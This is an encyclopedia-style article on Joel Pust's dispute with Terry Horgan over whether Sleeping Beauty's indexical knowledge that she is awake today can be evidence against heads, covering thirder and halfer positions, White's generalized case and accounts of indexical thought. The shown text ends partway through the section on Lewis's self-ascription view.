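# Pust's reply to Horgan on indexical knowledge in the Sleeping Beauty problem

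## The Sleeping Beauty problem and Horgan's argument for one third

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in epistemology about how a rational person should adjust her degrees of belief when she loses track of what day it is. Experimenters wake Beauty either once or twice, depending on the toss of a fair coin, and she cannot tell one waking from the other. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads? Most philosophers who have published on the question answer 1/3, and most of the rest answer 1/2. Terry Horgan, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, defends 1/3 by arguing that "I am awakened today" is new evidence against heads, which Beauty can take into account at the moment of waking. Joel Pust, of the University of Delaware, disputed this claim in 2008. Horgan replied the same year, and Pust's rejoinder appeared in the journal *Synthese*, online in 2011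 and in print in 2013. They disagree about whether knowledge expressed with words like "I", "now" and "today" can ever have a probability below 1, as it must if Beauty is to update on it.

### The experiment and the rival answers

The philosophical debate started from the version of the problem in Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Robert Stalnaker had named the problem after learning of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. On Sunday, researchers explain the whole plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her briefly on Monday. If a coin lands heads, she then sleeps until Wednesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of the Monday waking and wake her briefly again on Tuesday. She cannot tell from a waking which day it is.

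In some versions of the problem, the researchers toss the coin before the Monday waking and in others after it, but most authors think this makes no difference to the answer. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, points out that Elga's researchers erase Beauty's memory of every waking and David Lewis's erase her memory of Monday's waking however the coin lands, while several later authors have them erase Monday's only after tails.

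A credence is a degree of belief, running from 0 to 1. Everyone agrees that on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. Thirders hold that it should be 1/3 when she wakes, and halfers that it should still be 1/2. Halfers then split over what happens if the experimenters go on to tell her that it is Monday. Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, lays out the positions in a table much like this one:

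| Credence in heads | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row depends on conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. On learning E, a person should set her new credence in H to her old credence in H given E:

new P(H) = old P(H | E) = old P(H and E) / old P(E)

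For instance, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number should raise her credence in a six from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3.

To apply the rule to Beauty, we can label the possibilities about today by coin and day as H-Mon, H-Tue, T-Mon and T-Tue. She sleeps through H-Tue, so three remain when she wakes. A thirder gives each of them 1/3. Learning that it is Monday rules out T-Tue and raises the thirder's credence in heads to (1/3)/(2/3), or 1/2. A Lewisian halfer gives H-Mon 1/2 and typically divides the other half equally between the two tails days, so learning that it is Monday raises the credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3. That is an odd credence to have in a fair coin landing heads, especially if nobody has tossed it yet. Double halfers such as Bostrom, Briggs and Meacham avoid this result by denying that Beauty should conditionalize on "today is Monday". Ackermans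 counts Pust as a double halfer.

Elga's argument for 1/3 has two steps. If Beauty learned on waking that the coin had landed tails, she would have no more reason to think it Monday than Tuesday, so T-Mon and T-Tue must have equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin that evening, and her credence that a future toss of a fair coin will land heads should be 1/2. H-Mon and T-Mon must therefore also have equal credence. The three credences are equal and sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

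Lewis replied in 2001 that only new relevant evidence can change a rational credence. Beauty knew all along that the researchers would wake her at least once. When they do, she learns nothing that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads should stay where it was on Sunday.

Elga and Lewis disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be when she wakes, but both think that waking gives her no new relevant evidence. For Elga, new information must rule out a possible world, a complete way things might have gone. Beauty wakes at some point whether the coin lands heads or tails, so waking rules out no world. Elga explains the drop to 1/3 by a change in how her place in time bears on the coin. On waking, she gives heads a credence of 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Since she thinks Monday is twice as likely as Tuesday, her overall credence in heads is (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(0),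 or 1/3.

Elga accepts that his view conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under this principle, a person who foresees that she will rationally hold a particular credence, having learned nothing and suffered no mental mishap in between, should already hold it. On Sunday Beauty can be certain that she will rationally believe heads to degree 1/3 the next day under these conditions, yet she should believe it to degree 1/2 now. A thirder who could identify evidence that Beauty gains on waking would avoid this conflict.

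### Knowledge that needs the word "today"

The evidence that Horgan points to is essentially indexical, meaning that Beauty expresses it with a word such as "I", "now" or "today", and that no description without such words can replace it. In *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty*, Brian Weatherson quotes an example from Andy Egan. Egan can believe that his own trousers are on fire without believing that Egan's are, and can want somebody to turn an extinguisher on him right now without wanting anybody to turn one on Egan at 5:41 p.m. This could happen if he had forgotten his name and had no watch, and he would still know what to do about the fire.

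Beauty knows on Sunday that the experimenters will wake her on Monday and that they will wake her at least once. On waking, she can add "I am awakened today by the experimenters". She cannot replace "today" with "Monday", because she does not know that today is Monday. Replacing it with "at least once" would give a weaker claim, since someone awakened at least once may be asleep today.

Conditionalization works badly for indexical knowledge. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, gives a simple case. At 12:00 a person knows that it is 12:00, and five minutes later she learns that it is 12:05. Her credence at 12:00 in "it is 12:05" was 0, so conditionalizing on it would require dividing by 0. Beauty has the same problem. On Sunday she knows that it is Sunday, so her credence is 0 in "today is Monday" and in each of the four possibilities about today. She therefore has no useful Sunday credences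 about "today" to carry over to the next morning.

### Horgan's argument

Horgan avoids this problem by having Beauty do all her reasoning after she wakes. He first made the argument in *Sleeping Beauty Awakened* (2004) and restated it in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* (2007), in reply to a challenge from Roger White. The argument starts from H-Tue, the possibility that the coin lands heads and today is Tuesday. Nothing Beauty knew on Sunday excludes H-Tue, but what she knows on waking does, because she would be asleep if it were true. So, on Horgan's view, she has learned something relevant to the coin toss.

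To find out how much it matters, Beauty brackets part of what she knows, that is, she sets it aside and asks how probable the four possibilities are relative to the rest. Horgan calls these values preliminary probabilities. Two pieces of knowledge go into the brackets:

- "I am awakened today by the experimenters"
- "I am awake now"

Beauty must bracket "I am awake now" along with her knowledge that H-Tue is false. Otherwise she could work out from the rules of the experiment that H-Tue is false, and the bracketing would achieve nothing.

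Beauty keeps her knowledge that today is either Monday or Tuesday. She must also still know that the coin is fair and what the rules of the experiment are, since the later steps rely on both. Given only the knowledge she keeps, heads and tails are equally likely, as are Monday and Tuesday, and the coin's result is independent of the day. Each of the four combinations of result and day therefore has probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

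Beauty then restores what she bracketed, by conditionalizing on "I am awakened today". Three of the four possibilities include a waking today, so that statement has a preliminary probability of 3/4, and she divides by it:

| Possibility about today | Preliminary probability | Given "I am awakened today" |
|---|---|---|
| H-Mon | 1/4 | (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 |
| H-Tue | 1/4 | 0/(3/4) = 0 |
| T-Mon | 1/4 | (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 |
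| T-Tue | 1/4 | (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 |

Only H-Mon is left on the heads side, so heads ends at 1/3 and tails at 2/3.

Counting days also gives one third. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin will land heads about 500 times and tails about 500 times. These runs contain 2,000 Mondays and Tuesdays, about 500 for each combination of day and coin result. Beauty sleeps through the 500 Tuesdays that follow heads, so she wakes on 1,500 days, 500 of which belong to heads runs. A halfer can accept these numbers and still deny that Beauty should treat today as a random draw from the 2,000 days.

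The exact answer of 1/3 requires Monday and Tuesday to be equally likely, so that each of the four possibilities starts at 1/4, but any preliminary probability above 0 for H-Tue puts heads below 1/2. If Beauty gave Monday a preliminary probability of m and still treated the coin and the day as independent, her final probability for heads would be m/(1 + m). This is 1/3 when m = 1/2 and about 0.47 when m = 0.9. It reaches 1/2 only when m = 1, which gives H-Tue a probability of 0. Adding more days doesn't change the answer of 1/3. If Beauty also left it open that today is Wednesday, when she wakes without the experimenters' help, she would start with six possibilities at 1/6 each. Conditionalizing on "I am awakened today by the experimenters" would leave the same three, again at 1/3 each.

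When the experimenters erase Beauty's memory matters slightly here. In Horgan's 2007 version they do it only after tails, so if the coin landed heads, Beauty would still have her memories of Monday stored while she slept on Tuesday. If she kept the knowledge that she has no such memories, she could arguably rule out H-Tue on that basis alone, so this knowledge would have to be bracketed too. Elga's and Lewis's versions do not raise this difficulty, because Beauty loses her memory of Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails.

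### Updating at a single time

Horgan calls the procedure synchronic Bayesian updating because the starting point and the result belong to the same time. In ordinary conditionalization, which is diachronic, Beauty would revise on Monday the credences she held on Sunday. But the four possibilities about today arise for her only after she wakes, when she no longer knows which day it is. The probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3 are therefore both probabilities for her on Monday, and they differ only in how much of her Monday knowledge they are based on.

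Horgan argues that this is less novel than it looks. Even when a person conditionalizes in the familiar way, she starts from probabilities relative to everything she now knows except the new item. In the familiar cases, that is also what she knew earlier, so these probabilities match her earlier credences, but Horgan's view does not require them to. He calls his position "Bayesian thirdism", though he rejects the package of subjectivist views about probability often called Bayesianism.

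Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius independently reached a similar argument, but in theirs Beauty actually has the credences of 1/4. They change the story so that she also has an experience on the Tuesday after heads, and only a little later notices a sign that it is H-Tue. For a short while she divides her credence equally among the four possibilities. If the sign doesn't appear, she rules out H-Tue and moves to 1/3. Horgan thinks his own approach captures the spirit of theirs, and it needs no change to the story. But in the original story nobody ever has a credence of 1/4 in H-Tue, because by the time Beauty can consider whether it is H-Tue, she is awake and knows that it isn't.

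Halfers have found the starting values suspicious for other reasons. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defended the halfer side against Horgan at a workshop at the Australian National University, gives two in his blog post *Terry Horgan on Sleeping Beauty*. The first is that Beauty remembers what she believed on Sunday, and a rational person should normally defer to her earlier self. On Sunday she was certain that the next thing she would learn was that somebody had just woken her, and her credence in heads given that was 1/2. If she has learned nothing else since, it should still be 1/2. The second is that Horgan in effect makes Beauty start again from a state in which she has forgotten everything, and then relearn the set-up from memory, when she could simply have kept her earlier beliefs.

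Neither objection is decisive, and Schwarz narrows the disagreement by conceding that the answer may depend on the question. If the question is how Beauty should revise her earlier beliefs, the answer is 1/2. If the question is what probability an ideal agent should give heads on Monday's evidence alone, the answer might be 1/3, at least in versions of the story where Beauty cannot rely on her memory of what she believed on Sunday. Horgan's method addresses the second question. A thirder will say this is the right question, since what Beauty should believe now depends on what she knows now.

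### White's generalized case

White's (2006) challenge, in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, tests the choice of evidence numerically. It replaces each scheduled waking with a device that wakes Beauty with some chance c, greater than 0 and at most 1. If the coin lands heads, the experimenters switch the device on only on Monday. If it lands tails, they switch it on on both Monday and Tuesday. When c is 1, this is the original problem. When c is below 1, Beauty might sleep through the whole experiment, so even a halfer must agree that she learns something relevant by waking, namely that she is awake at least once.

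The chance of at least one waking is c after heads. After tails it is 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c². Conditionalizing on "I am awake at least once" therefore gives

P(heads) = (1/2)c / [(1/2)c + (1/2)(2c − c²)] = 1/(3 − c)

At c = 1 this is 1/2, the halfer's answer to the original problem. At c = 1/2 it is 0.4, and as c shrinks towards 0 it approaches 1/3. White finds this a happy result for halfers. The main thirder arguments give 1/3 whatever the value of c, and White thinks that cannot be right, because the evidence favours tails more strongly when c is small. (White says that the "difference" between the two chances grows as c falls. Strictly it is their ratio, 2 − c, that does so.)

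Horgan accepts that the thirder's answer stays fixed and sees nothing wrong with it. The preliminary probabilities are 1/4 each, as before. The joint probability of H-Mon and a waking today is now c/4, and the same goes for T-Mon and T-Tue, while for H-Tue it is 0. The total is 3c/4, and c cancels:

P(heads) = (c/4)/(3c/4) = 1/3

One method counts runs in which Beauty wakes at least once, and the other counts wakings. In 800 runs with c = 1/2, the coin lands heads in about 400, and Beauty wakes in 200 of those. In the 400 tails runs, she wakes once in 200 and twice in 100. Heads therefore accounts for 200 of the 500 runs with a waking, or 0.4, but 200 of the 600 wakings, or 1/3. When c is tiny, double wakings are so rare that the two methods give nearly the same result, which is why White's formula approaches 1/3 as c approaches 0.

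Horgan objects that 1/(3 − c) comes from conditionalizing on only part of what Beauty has learned. She knows that she is awakened at least once, but she also knows the stronger fact that she is awakened today. A rational person updates on the strongest relevant evidence she has, and if Beauty does that, the result does not depend on c. Horgan suggests that White's reasoning looks natural to anyone who already assumes that waking brings no new evidence in the original problem, because then "at least once" is the most that Beauty could learn in the generalized one. Since Elga makes that assumption, Horgan thinks the case is a difficulty for Elga's kind of thirder, and he counts this in favour of the Bayesian kind.

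In White's more extreme example, c is 0.1, and after tails the experimenters switch the device on once a day for 25 days. Beauty's chance of waking at least once is then about 0.93 after tails and only 0.1 after heads. White thinks so large a gap must affect her credence, yet by the thirder's reasoning her credence should be the same as if c were 1 and there were no gap. Horgan's method does give heads 1/26 for every c, whereas updating on "at least once" gives roughly 0.10 when c is 0.1. But the fixed figure is not perverse, because two effects cancel exactly as c rises towards 1. The fact that Beauty wakes at some point favours tails less, while the number of wakings she can expect after tails, given that she wakes at all, goes up.

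That defence works only if "I am awake today" gives Beauty evidence about the coin that "I am awake at least once" does not. White doubts this, remarking that it is hard to see what "I am awake now" could have to do with how the coin landed. Horgan answers that it rules out H-Tue, which had a preliminary probability of 1/4. Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, calls this the clearest account anyone has given of why Beauty has evidence against heads, but rejects it, arguing that the preliminary probability of H-Tue is 0.

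## Can "I am awake now" have a probability below one?

Horgan's Beauty brackets her knowledge that she is awake now. Pust accepts that she can ask what the rest of her knowledge supports, but argues that "I am awake now" still has probability 1 when she does so, because nobody who is considering the question could rationally doubt that she is conscious. The argument has seven steps, which Ackermans quotes in full. In paraphrase:

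1. The epistemic probability of a statement is how strongly someone in a logically possible epistemic situation ought to believe it.
2. Every possible agent, in every such situation, ought to be certain of "I am conscious now".
3. So "I am conscious now" has a preliminary probability of 1 for Beauty.
4. "I am conscious now only if the experimenters awaken me today" also has a preliminary probability of 1.
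5. So "I am awakened today by the experimenters" has a preliminary probability of 1.
6. Given that statement, H-Tue has a preliminary probability of 0.
7. So H-Tue has a preliminary probability of 0.

Steps 3, 5 and 7 only draw conclusions, and steps 4 and 6 follow from the set-up. In Horgan's version Beauty's sleep is dreamless, and she keeps her knowledge that today is Monday or Tuesday, so she can be conscious only if the experimenters wake her. They do not wake her on the Tuesday after heads. (Step 4 fails if Beauty dreams, and Ackermans builds an argument for 1/3 on that.)

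That leaves steps 1 and 2. Someone in dreamless sleep still has beliefs, and she ought not to be certain that she is conscious, so step 2 must be limited to people who can consider the statement. With that limit, it is hard to deny. Step 1 is more contentious, though it requires only that somebody with the information Beauty keeps could rationally have a credence of 1/4 in H-Tue, not that Beauty ever had it herself. Somebody could in Dorr and Arntzenius's story, where Beauty has an experience on the Tuesday after heads. But that story changes the rules of the experiment, and the information Horgan's Beauty keeps includes the original rules.

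### What the objection removes

If "I am awakened today" already has probability 1, conditionalizing on it changes nothing:

P(H-Mon | awakened today) = P(H-Mon and awakened today) / P(awakened today) = P(H-Mon) / 1

Beauty ends with whatever values she started with. She could start with 1/3 for each of H-Mon, T-Mon and T-Tue, as a thirder would, or with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as a Lewisian halfer would.

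Beauty also can no longer use Horgan's reasons for the starting probabilities. He treated heads and tails as equally likely, and Monday and Tuesday as equally likely. If H-Tue has probability 0, then H-Mon must be as probable as heads, and T-Tue as probable as Tuesday. If heads and Tuesday each had probability 1/2, T-Mon would then have probability 0, although it is plainly possible. So Beauty must give up at least one of the even splits. A thirder gives up both, assigning 1/3 to heads and 2/3 to Monday, while a Lewisian halfer keeps heads at 1/2 and assigns 3/4 to Monday.

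The seven steps don't favour either choice. A thirder can still reach 1/3 by Elga's argument, which never gives H-Tue a positive probability. But Horgan loses his derivation of 1/3, and with it his explanation of why waking is evidence against heads.

### Old evidence and certainties

People often set aside something they know in order to judge how much it matters. Pust (2007), in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation*, explains why this usually works and why it fails for "I am conscious". On the standard Bayesian definition, E is evidence for H, given background knowledge K, when

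P(H | E and K) > P(H | K)

If K already includes E, the two sides are equal. The fingerprints on the safe would then not count as evidence against Ted for a detective who has known about them for a week. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. A common remedy is to take the fingerprints out of K and ask how confident the detective would be of Ted's guilt without them.

Pust thinks such remedies may well work for fingerprints, because the detective could have failed to know about them. But no rational person could fail to know "I exist" or "I am conscious", so removing these from K leaves a body of knowledge that nobody could have. Pust calls this the strong problem of old evidence. He concludes that neither statement, nor anything that follows from them a priori, can be evidence for anything.

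Pust supports the claim of certainty with an argument about betting. Many Bayesians hold that credences should obey the rules of probability because a bookmaker could otherwise sell a person bets that lose money however things turn out. A bookmaker could do the same to someone less than certain of her own existence, since she can never win a bet that she does not exist. The bookmaker would need to know only that she exists. To exploit doubts about whether water is H₂O, he would need to know some chemistry, so those doubts need not be irrational. This is a good argument for step 2, but it doesn't count against Horgan's figure of 1/4, because Horgan never proposes that Beauty should bet at those odds.

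Pust's conclusion also matters outside the Sleeping Beauty problem. According to the Doomsday Argument, a person's place in the order of human births is evidence that there will be fewer humans in total. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock reply that a person's existence is evidence for more humans, and that the two effects cancel. They admit that nobody could have had the prior probabilities this requires, but regard that as the ordinary problem of old evidence. Pust answers that a hypothetical state of belief can solve the ordinary problem only if somebody could be in it. In *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes*, Draper, Draper and Pust use similar assumptions about epistemic probability to argue against a "Cartesian argument" for many universes.

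If twelve marksmen each fire twelve rounds at a prisoner and all 144 shots miss, the prisoner seems to have evidence that they meant to miss. Pust agrees, but says the evidence consists of statements like "I exist after the firing squad fires", which the prisoner could have doubted beforehand. "I exist now", by contrast, is certain whenever he considers it. If those words express a different claim each time he thinks them, the later claim might be evidence relative to his earlier situation, but only because it amounts to the fact that he has continued to exist.

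Beauty's closest counterpart to "I exist after the firing squad fires" is "I am awake on Monday or Tuesday". In the original experiment she was already certain of this on Sunday, so she cannot update on it when she wakes. In White's generalized version, the device might never wake her, so on Sunday she could doubt it. Pust's objection therefore lets a halfer update on "I am awake on Monday or Tuesday" in White's version, but it blocks Horgan's update on "I am awakened today" in both versions.

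### Horgan's reply

Horgan (2008), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, replies that it is irrelevant whether anybody could be in the situation Pust describes. The information Beauty keeps after bracketing supports H-Tue to degree 1/4, even though she could never be in an epistemic situation in which H-Tue was true. This amounts to rejecting step 1. Horgan can agree that Beauty should be certain she is awake and still deny that this fixes how strongly the rest of her information supports "I am awake now".

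Rational credence does seem to differ from degree of support in some cases. Nobody can rationally believe the statement "no conscious beings exist now", since anyone who considers it is conscious. But if the whole universe were now too hot for atoms to form, that fact would support the statement very strongly, whether or not anyone was there to consider it. Similarly, Horgan's figure of 1/4 measures how strongly the fair coin, the rules of the experiment and "today is Monday or Tuesday" together support H-Tue. It is not a credence that Beauty has or should have.

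### Climenhaga's urns

Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, argues that the probabilities people ordinarily reason with are degrees of support. On this view, the probability of A given B is a relation between the two propositions that doesn't depend on anyone's mind. If B supports A to degree r, then, roughly, someone whose evidence is B should believe A to degree r. Climenhaga argues for the view with three cases that share the same calculation.

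In the simplest case, Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. Only afterwards does he learn that a coin toss selected the urn from two candidates. Urn 1 held two black balls and one white, and urn 2 held one black and two white. He works out the probability that he drew from urn 1:

P(urn 1 | white) = (1/2)(1/3) / [(1/2)(1/3) + (1/2)(2/3)] = 1/3

The calculation is correct, but it uses a probability of 1/3 for drawing white from urn 1. Clark does not have that credence now, because he already knows that the ball was white, and he did not have it earlier, because he had not yet thought of the two candidate urns.

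Climenhaga uses an example to rule out the view that the prior probability is the credence Clark would have had if he had thought of the hypotheses before learning the ball's colour. In the example, somebody places Ernest in an urn at birth and pulls him out holding a white ball, so he learns the colour before he has any credences. When Ernest later hears how a coin toss selected the urn, he can do the same calculation as Clark and get the same answer, although there was never a time when he had credences and didn't know the colour.

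In the third case, God tells Conrad that a coin toss at the beginning of the universe selected one of the two urns and that God then drew a ball from it. Conscious things would evolve only if the ball was white. Conrad knows that conscious things exist and concludes that the probability of urn 1 is 1/3. In his calculation, he assigns "conscious things exist" a probability of 1/3 given urn 1 and 2/3 given urn 2, though no rational agent could have either value as a credence. He can also work out that urn 1 has a probability of 2/3 given that nothing conscious exists, which nobody could have as evidence. Climenhaga thinks these values are obviously right and rejects Pust's 2007 conclusion because it conflicts with them.

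Pust need not deny that Conrad's answer is 1/3. If "conscious things exist" has probability 1 throughout, Conrad can't use his calculation, but he could still hold that urn 1 has probability 1/3 for anyone able to consider the matter. He would, however, lack a reason for giving 1/3 to an urn that a fair coin selected. If the ball had instead settled whether oak trees would evolve, everyone could accept the calculation, since a rational person can doubt whether there are oak trees. It would be odd if the same reasoning failed just because the ball settled whether there would be conscious things. This is a strong reason to doubt step 1 as a general account of epistemic probability.

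A defender of step 1 might appeal to the credences of an ideal reasoner who has no evidence, not even that she is conscious. Climenhaga replies that such a reasoner may be unable to think about consciousness, if having the concept requires knowing one's own consciousness. And we would find out what she would believe about Conrad's urns by counting the balls and looking at the rules, so her beliefs add nothing to the explanation.

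Climenhaga also argues that how people should use Bayes' theorem depends on whether the hypothesis helps to explain the evidence, not on the order in which they learn things. By this test, Horgan divides Beauty's knowledge correctly, because the coin and the day together explain whether the experimenters wake her.

But Beauty's case differs from Conrad's in two ways. First, what Conrad learns from God fixes every number in his calculation, whereas no chance process selects which day is today, so Horgan has to base his even split between Monday and Tuesday on the lack of any reason to favour one of them. Second, "conscious things exist" contains no indexical, while H-Tue is a claim about today. Conrad's case shows that a claim can have a probability below 1 even if nobody could doubt it, but not that the information Beauty keeps gives H-Tue a probability of 1/4.

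### From support to belief

Pust had already considered an appeal to degrees of support in *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation*. In James Hawthorne's version, a rational person has two sets of probabilities, one for degrees of belief and one for degrees of support. At each time, her credence in a hypothesis should match the support it gets from her total evidence. Pust finds this a very plausible answer to the ordinary problem of old evidence, but poses a dilemma for anyone who extends it to "I am conscious". If the degrees of support are credences that somebody could have, then "I am conscious" has probability 1 among them too. If they are not, they no longer explain what makes something evidence. E is evidence for H because knowing E makes it rational to be more confident of H than one would be without that knowledge, and nobody can fail to know that she is conscious.

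Horgan can accept Hawthorne's rule. Beauty's total evidence includes her being awake, so if that evidence supports heads to degree 1/3, her credence should be 1/3. Nobody has to believe H-Tue to degree 1/4. The dilemma is a greater threat to his further claim that being awake is evidence against heads, since nobody could consider how the coin landed without being awake.

Schwarz's objections to the preliminary probabilities would stand even if H-Tue could have a probability of 1/4. The objection that Beauty should defer to her Sunday credence applies only to versions of the story in which the Monday and Tuesday wakings both count as coming directly after Sunday. A thirder can object that by Tuesday Beauty has already been awake once and forgotten it.

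The objection that Horgan makes Beauty start over does not depend on that detail, but Schwarz admits that the objection has a drawback, since it would require Beauty to keep her Sunday credence even if she had no direct evidence of what it was.

Schwarz had conceded that the answer may depend on which question is asked. In a later blog post, *Sleeping Beauty is testing a hypothesis*, Schwarz goes further and suggests that the thirder position presupposes a notion of evidential support distinct from degree of belief. Schwarz accepts the halfer answer for belief and the thirder answer for support. If that combination is coherent, Horgan could be right that Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3, even if her credence in heads should be 1/2. To show that her credence should be 1/3, Horgan also needs a rule like Hawthorne's, on which Beauty's credence should match the support from her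 present evidence, whatever she believed on Sunday.

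## Pust's rejoinder: evidential support and three accounts of indexical thought

A degree of support relates a body of information to a claim. Horgan's reply leaves open what the claim is when Beauty thinks "I am awake now" or "today is Tuesday", and philosophers disagree about what such thoughts express. Pust's rejoinder, *Sleeping Beauty, Evidential Support and Indexical Knowledge* (2013), considers the three major accounts of indexical thought. Pust argues that the most plausible account of degrees of support contradicts essential elements of Horgan's argument when it is combined with any of the three in a way that plausibly constrains rational credence. The reasoning given here for each account is reconstructed from that thesis, the literature Pust cites and Pust's related papers.

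### Why support must constrain credence

In his rejoinder, Pust cites Rudolf Carnap and James Hawthorne on evidential support. Carnap assigns a weight to each complete way things might be, and the degree to which evidence E supports hypothesis H is the share of E's weight that falls on cases where H is also true. "The die landed on an even number" covers three equally weighted outcomes, one of which is a six, so it supports a six to degree 1/3 even if nobody is thinking about the die. In *A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency & Relevance Confirmation*, Pust (2021) attributes to both Carnap and Hawthorne the rule that a person's credence should match the support from her total evidence.

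Horgan needs this rule to derive Beauty's credence from evidential support, but it is less clear whether the rule holds for someone in her position. If the coin lands tails, she cannot retain what she learned on Monday. Schwarz (2025) investigates which fallback norms should govern the beliefs of people who lose information in this way.

Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, calls the probability of a hypothesis given the total evidence its overall support. Horgan puts the overall support for heads at 1/3, but he derives this from what Beauty's information supports without her knowledge that she is awakened today. Relative to that information, "I am awakened today" must have a probability of 3/4 and "today is Monday" a probability of 1/2. His argument needs an account of indexical thought that allows both probabilities.

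Judging by the works Pust cites, the three accounts say that a person who thinks "I am awake now" believes one of the following:

- an ordinary proposition about a person and a time, which she grasps in a special way (John Perry, Nathan Salmon and David Braun defend versions of this)
- a proposition that only she can grasp, and only at that time (Roderick Chisholm held a view of this kind in the 1970s)
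- no proposition at all, but a property that she ascribes to herself (David Lewis's view, and later Chisholm's)

### Ordinary propositions grasped in a special way

Perry describes a professor who believes all morning that a department meeting starts at noon, but sets off only when he comes to believe that it starts now. On the first account, he believes the same proposition throughout, but at noon he grasps it in a new way, under a different mode of presentation.

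When Beauty thinks "today is Monday" on Monday, she therefore believes of Monday that it is Monday, which could not be false. If she has the same thought on Tuesday, she believes of Tuesday that it is Monday, which could not be true. Carnap's weights give such propositions a value of 1 or 0, never 1/2. Horgan's procedure then gives a different result on each day:

| Value relative to the retained information | On Monday | On Tuesday |
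|---|---|---|
| H-Mon | 1/2 | 0 |
| H-Tue | 0 | 1/2 |
| T-Mon | 1/2 | 0 |
| T-Tue | 0 | 1/2 |
| "I am awakened today" | 1 | 1/2 |
| Heads, given "I am awakened today" | 1/2 | 0 |

On Monday, "I am awakened today" expresses the proposition that the experimenters wake Beauty on Monday. This follows from the rules, and she already believed it on Sunday, when she thought "they will wake me tomorrow", so it can hardly be new evidence. On Tuesday the same words express the proposition that they wake her on Tuesday, which is true only after tails. Heads would then have a probability of 1/2 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, although Beauty cannot tell the days apart. Weighting Monday twice as heavily as Tuesday gives an average of 1/3, as in Elga's calculation. But those weights are probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for the two days, which are not available on this account.

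Reading "Monday" as short for "the first day of the experiment" doesn't help Horgan. He could then say that the day on which Beauty wakes might not have been the first, since the researchers could have started earlier. But on Sunday she knew, of the day she then called "tomorrow", that it would be the first day. On Monday she still knows that proposition, even if she no longer recognises the day as "today".

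He could more plausibly object that the calculation proves too much. Everyone in the debate thinks Beauty should be unsure which day it is, but the calculation rules out a Lewisian halfer's credence of 3/4 in Monday as well as Horgan's 1/2. David Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, sees a general conflict between Bayesian credences and the view that beliefs about one object under two names have the same content. For example, a person can be sure that the evening star is a planet and doubt that the morning star is, though both are Venus.

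Support would therefore constrain rational credence only if it attached to a proposition together with a way of grasping it. Schwarz raises the same possibility for credences, observing that essentially indexical beliefs seem to come in degrees and to gain support from indexical evidence. Pust also holds that rational requirements depend on how one grasps a fact. An ideally rational Pust would have to be certain of his present credences as his own, but he could be uncertain whether the author of a particular paper had them at 11:01 p.m. on April 3, 2018, even if he was that author and that was the time.

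With support attached in this way, "today is Monday" can have a value of 1/2. But Beauty grasps "I am awake now" in a way she cannot doubt, whereas she could doubt "Beauty is awake on Tuesday" even while awake on Tuesday. Pust can therefore insist that "I am awake now" has a value of 1. To keep it at 3/4, Horgan would have to explain how a first-person, present-tense way of grasping a proposition gets any weight in a case where Beauty is asleep and isn't grasping anything. Carnap's weights cannot provide that explanation, because they apply to ways the world might be and not to ways of thinking about it.

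### Propositions that only Beauty can grasp

If indexical thoughts express propositions of limited accessibility, Beauty's "I am awake now" expresses a proposition that nobody else can ever think. Ackermans distinguishes entertaining such a proposition from referring to it. Someone who thinks "it is raining now" at 12:00 entertains a proposition that she can still refer to at 12:05 but can no longer entertain, and the same words then express a different proposition. Ackermans suggests that "today" could instead pick out a whole day, so that a person could entertain a proposition about today at any time that day. Even so, Horgan's Beauty would have no chance to doubt that the experimenters wake her today, because she is not conscious on either day until they do.

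A proposition can be false even in a situation where nobody can entertain it. If the researchers had cancelled the experiment and let Beauty sleep through Monday, the proposition she actually expresses by "I am awake now" would have been false. David Kaplan's example "I am here now" is similar. It is true whenever anyone thinks it, though the thinker could have been somewhere else. Horgan can therefore say that limited access to a proposition is a fact about thinkers and has no bearing on evidential support. This answer fits well with Climenhaga's view that support is a mind-independent relation between propositions.

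It is difficult to get both of Horgan's values by the same standard. If a proposition can have a value below 1 because it could have been false, then "I am awake now" qualifies, but "today is Monday" does not, because Monday could not have been Tuesday. If "today is Monday" instead has a value of 1/2 because Beauty cannot work out whether it is true, then "I am awake now" has a value of 1, because she can tell that it is true whenever she considers it.

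Horgan could reply that what matters is what the retained information settles by itself, regardless of what else someone who had it could tell. This reply is consistent, but the retained information includes "today is Monday or Tuesday", which is also a proposition of limited accessibility, so only Beauty could have this information, and only while conscious. Horgan would be assigning a value based on information considered apart from the only person who could have it. It is then hard to say what would make 1/4 right and 0 wrong.

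### Properties that Beauty ascribes to herself

Lewis imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Since they are missing no proposition, Lewis concluded that they lack knowledge of their own properties, and that all belief consists in ascribing properties to oneself. On this view, someone who thinks "I am awake now" ascribes to herself the property of being awake, and H-Tue is the property of being located on a Tuesday in a world where the coin lands heads.

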